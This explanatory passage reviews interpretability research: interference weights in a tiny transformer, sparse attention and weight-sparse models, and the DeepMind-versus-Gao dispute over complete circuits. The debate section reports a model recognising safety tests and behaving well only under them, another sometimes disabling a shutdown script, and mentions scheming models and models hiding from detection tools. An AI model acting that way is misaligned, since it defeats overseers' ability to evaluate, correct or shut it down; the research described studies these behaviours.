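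Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, examined the problem in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits, about 331 million in all. In one example, the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output.

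To find such weights, they measured two things. Helpfulness is the average rise in prediction loss when they remove a weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much the weight changes the output probabilities in either direction:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}_p(a)\right] ,$$

where $a$ lists what the weight adds to each logit and the variance uses the model's own probabilities $p$. Adding the same amount to every logit therefore counts as no effect, and so does raising a token that other parts of the model have already ruled out. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness moves the correct "E" up to second place.

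The size of a weight is thus an unreliable guide. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were the helpful ones. The weights were more misleading with a feature for line breaks in code. Its largest positive inputs seemed to come from token positions, but a second input through attention almost cancelled them.

Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the model's loss was about 3.3), but the remaining 30% are still far too many to read. In a random sample, almost half of the weights helped on average. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness might take only 2.4% of the weights, but that is still about 8 million, more than the original model has. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better way of scoring weights would help much. They think the model needs a different set of units, in which most weights are unnecessary.

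### Making the model itself sparser

Another approach is to change the model so that it has simpler circuits. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continued training existing models with a penalty on attention. Because softmax weights are never exactly zero, they added a gate for each pair of positions, open with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes the score to between 0 and 1. A closed gate blocks the pair completely. Training then solves

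$$\min \sum_{i,j} \sigma(q_i \cdot k_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{prediction loss} \le \tau ,$$

with the sum taken over all layers and $\tau$ set close to the original model's loss.

The sparse GPT-2 small used 0.22% of its attention connections, and the sparse OLMo-7B used 0.44%. When the task was to copy a string of letters, 9 heads were enough to account for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across the tasks tested, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention connections than the originals.

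Sparse attention also makes attribution graphs easier to explain. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model.

The retrained models had a slightly higher loss, with targets of 3.50 instead of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo. The researchers trained GPT-2 on sequences of only 64 tokens, so its result may not hold for long texts. The circuits also describe only the retrained model. The original may do the same task in a more complicated way that the simpler circuit doesn't show.

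In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers from scratch with only about one in a thousand weights nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. One circuit, which closes a Python string with the right quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

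This approach gives up more capability. According to Turner and colleagues' summary of the results, a sparser model is easier to interpret but less capable, although the trade-off improves with model size. They also cite a replication by Drori in which the small circuits could be unfaithful to the model's computation, so a small circuit needs the same checks as any other. The rest of such a model may also be unclear. Neuronpedia describes a project by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim that tries to work out what randomly chosen nonzero weights do.

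### The dispute over complete circuits

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons. Learned features leave a persistent approximation error. Self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. Important behaviour in current models also involves long written reasoning and repeated tool use, which are much more complicated than choosing one token.

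The team now starts from a safety problem, picks a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests because it had become good at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. They found the best direction by comparing just two prompts, and learned features did no better. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested confusion over which instruction took priority. Once the prompt made this clear, it always complied.

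Leo Gao, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's sparse models, replied within days in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He argues that researchers often can't tell from a model's behaviour alone which explanation of it is right, for example when the model may be scheming. He adds that a method that works for unknown reasons may fail without warning on future models, and that understanding why it works helps predict when it will stop working.

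Gao also disputes that progress has stalled. The heads in the Mary and John circuit have 1,664 channels in total. Sparse models handle tasks that Gao considers about as complex with around six channels and neurons, even when researchers replace everything outside the circuit with averages over all training text. Gao admits that the comparison is uneven, because OpenAI built new models for the purpose instead of explaining an existing one. Gao also concedes that this approach cannot scale to the largest models, that full understanding may be impossible, and that every existing technique scores zero by the strictest measures Gao knows of. Gao still hopes that a fully understood model the size of GPT-1 would show researchers how to understand a larger one.

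Readers objected to both positions. One reply to Gao's essay argues that a fully reliable answer about a model requires ruling out hidden structure everywhere in it, which no one could do. Self-repair and heads that oppose the right answer make even a weaker standard hard to meet. Another reply defends the ambitious approach by arguing that relying on simpler tools gives models an incentive to hide what those tools detect.

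A critic of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that nobody could have planned the most important scientific discoveries by asking what they would be useful for. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues instead that if interpretability has to beat methods that take fewer resources on every task, researchers will keep whatever wins, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

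The two camps agree more than their titles suggest. Google DeepMind wants reverse engineering to continue as one bet among several, and Gao agrees that research needs measurable tests. They disagree about which tests count. DeepMind would judge a circuit by whether it helps with a practical task, while Gao would accept a more faithful explanation of a tiny model as progress in itself.

DeepMind has the better evidence on what is useful now. But in both of its examples, the researchers had a specific suspicion to test, or could get one from the model's written reasoning. The team finds learned features most useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, and simpler methods better once there is a clear target. Its examples are therefore little evidence about the case that worries Gao most, in which a model's behaviour and written reasoning are both misleading and nobody knows what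 to look for.
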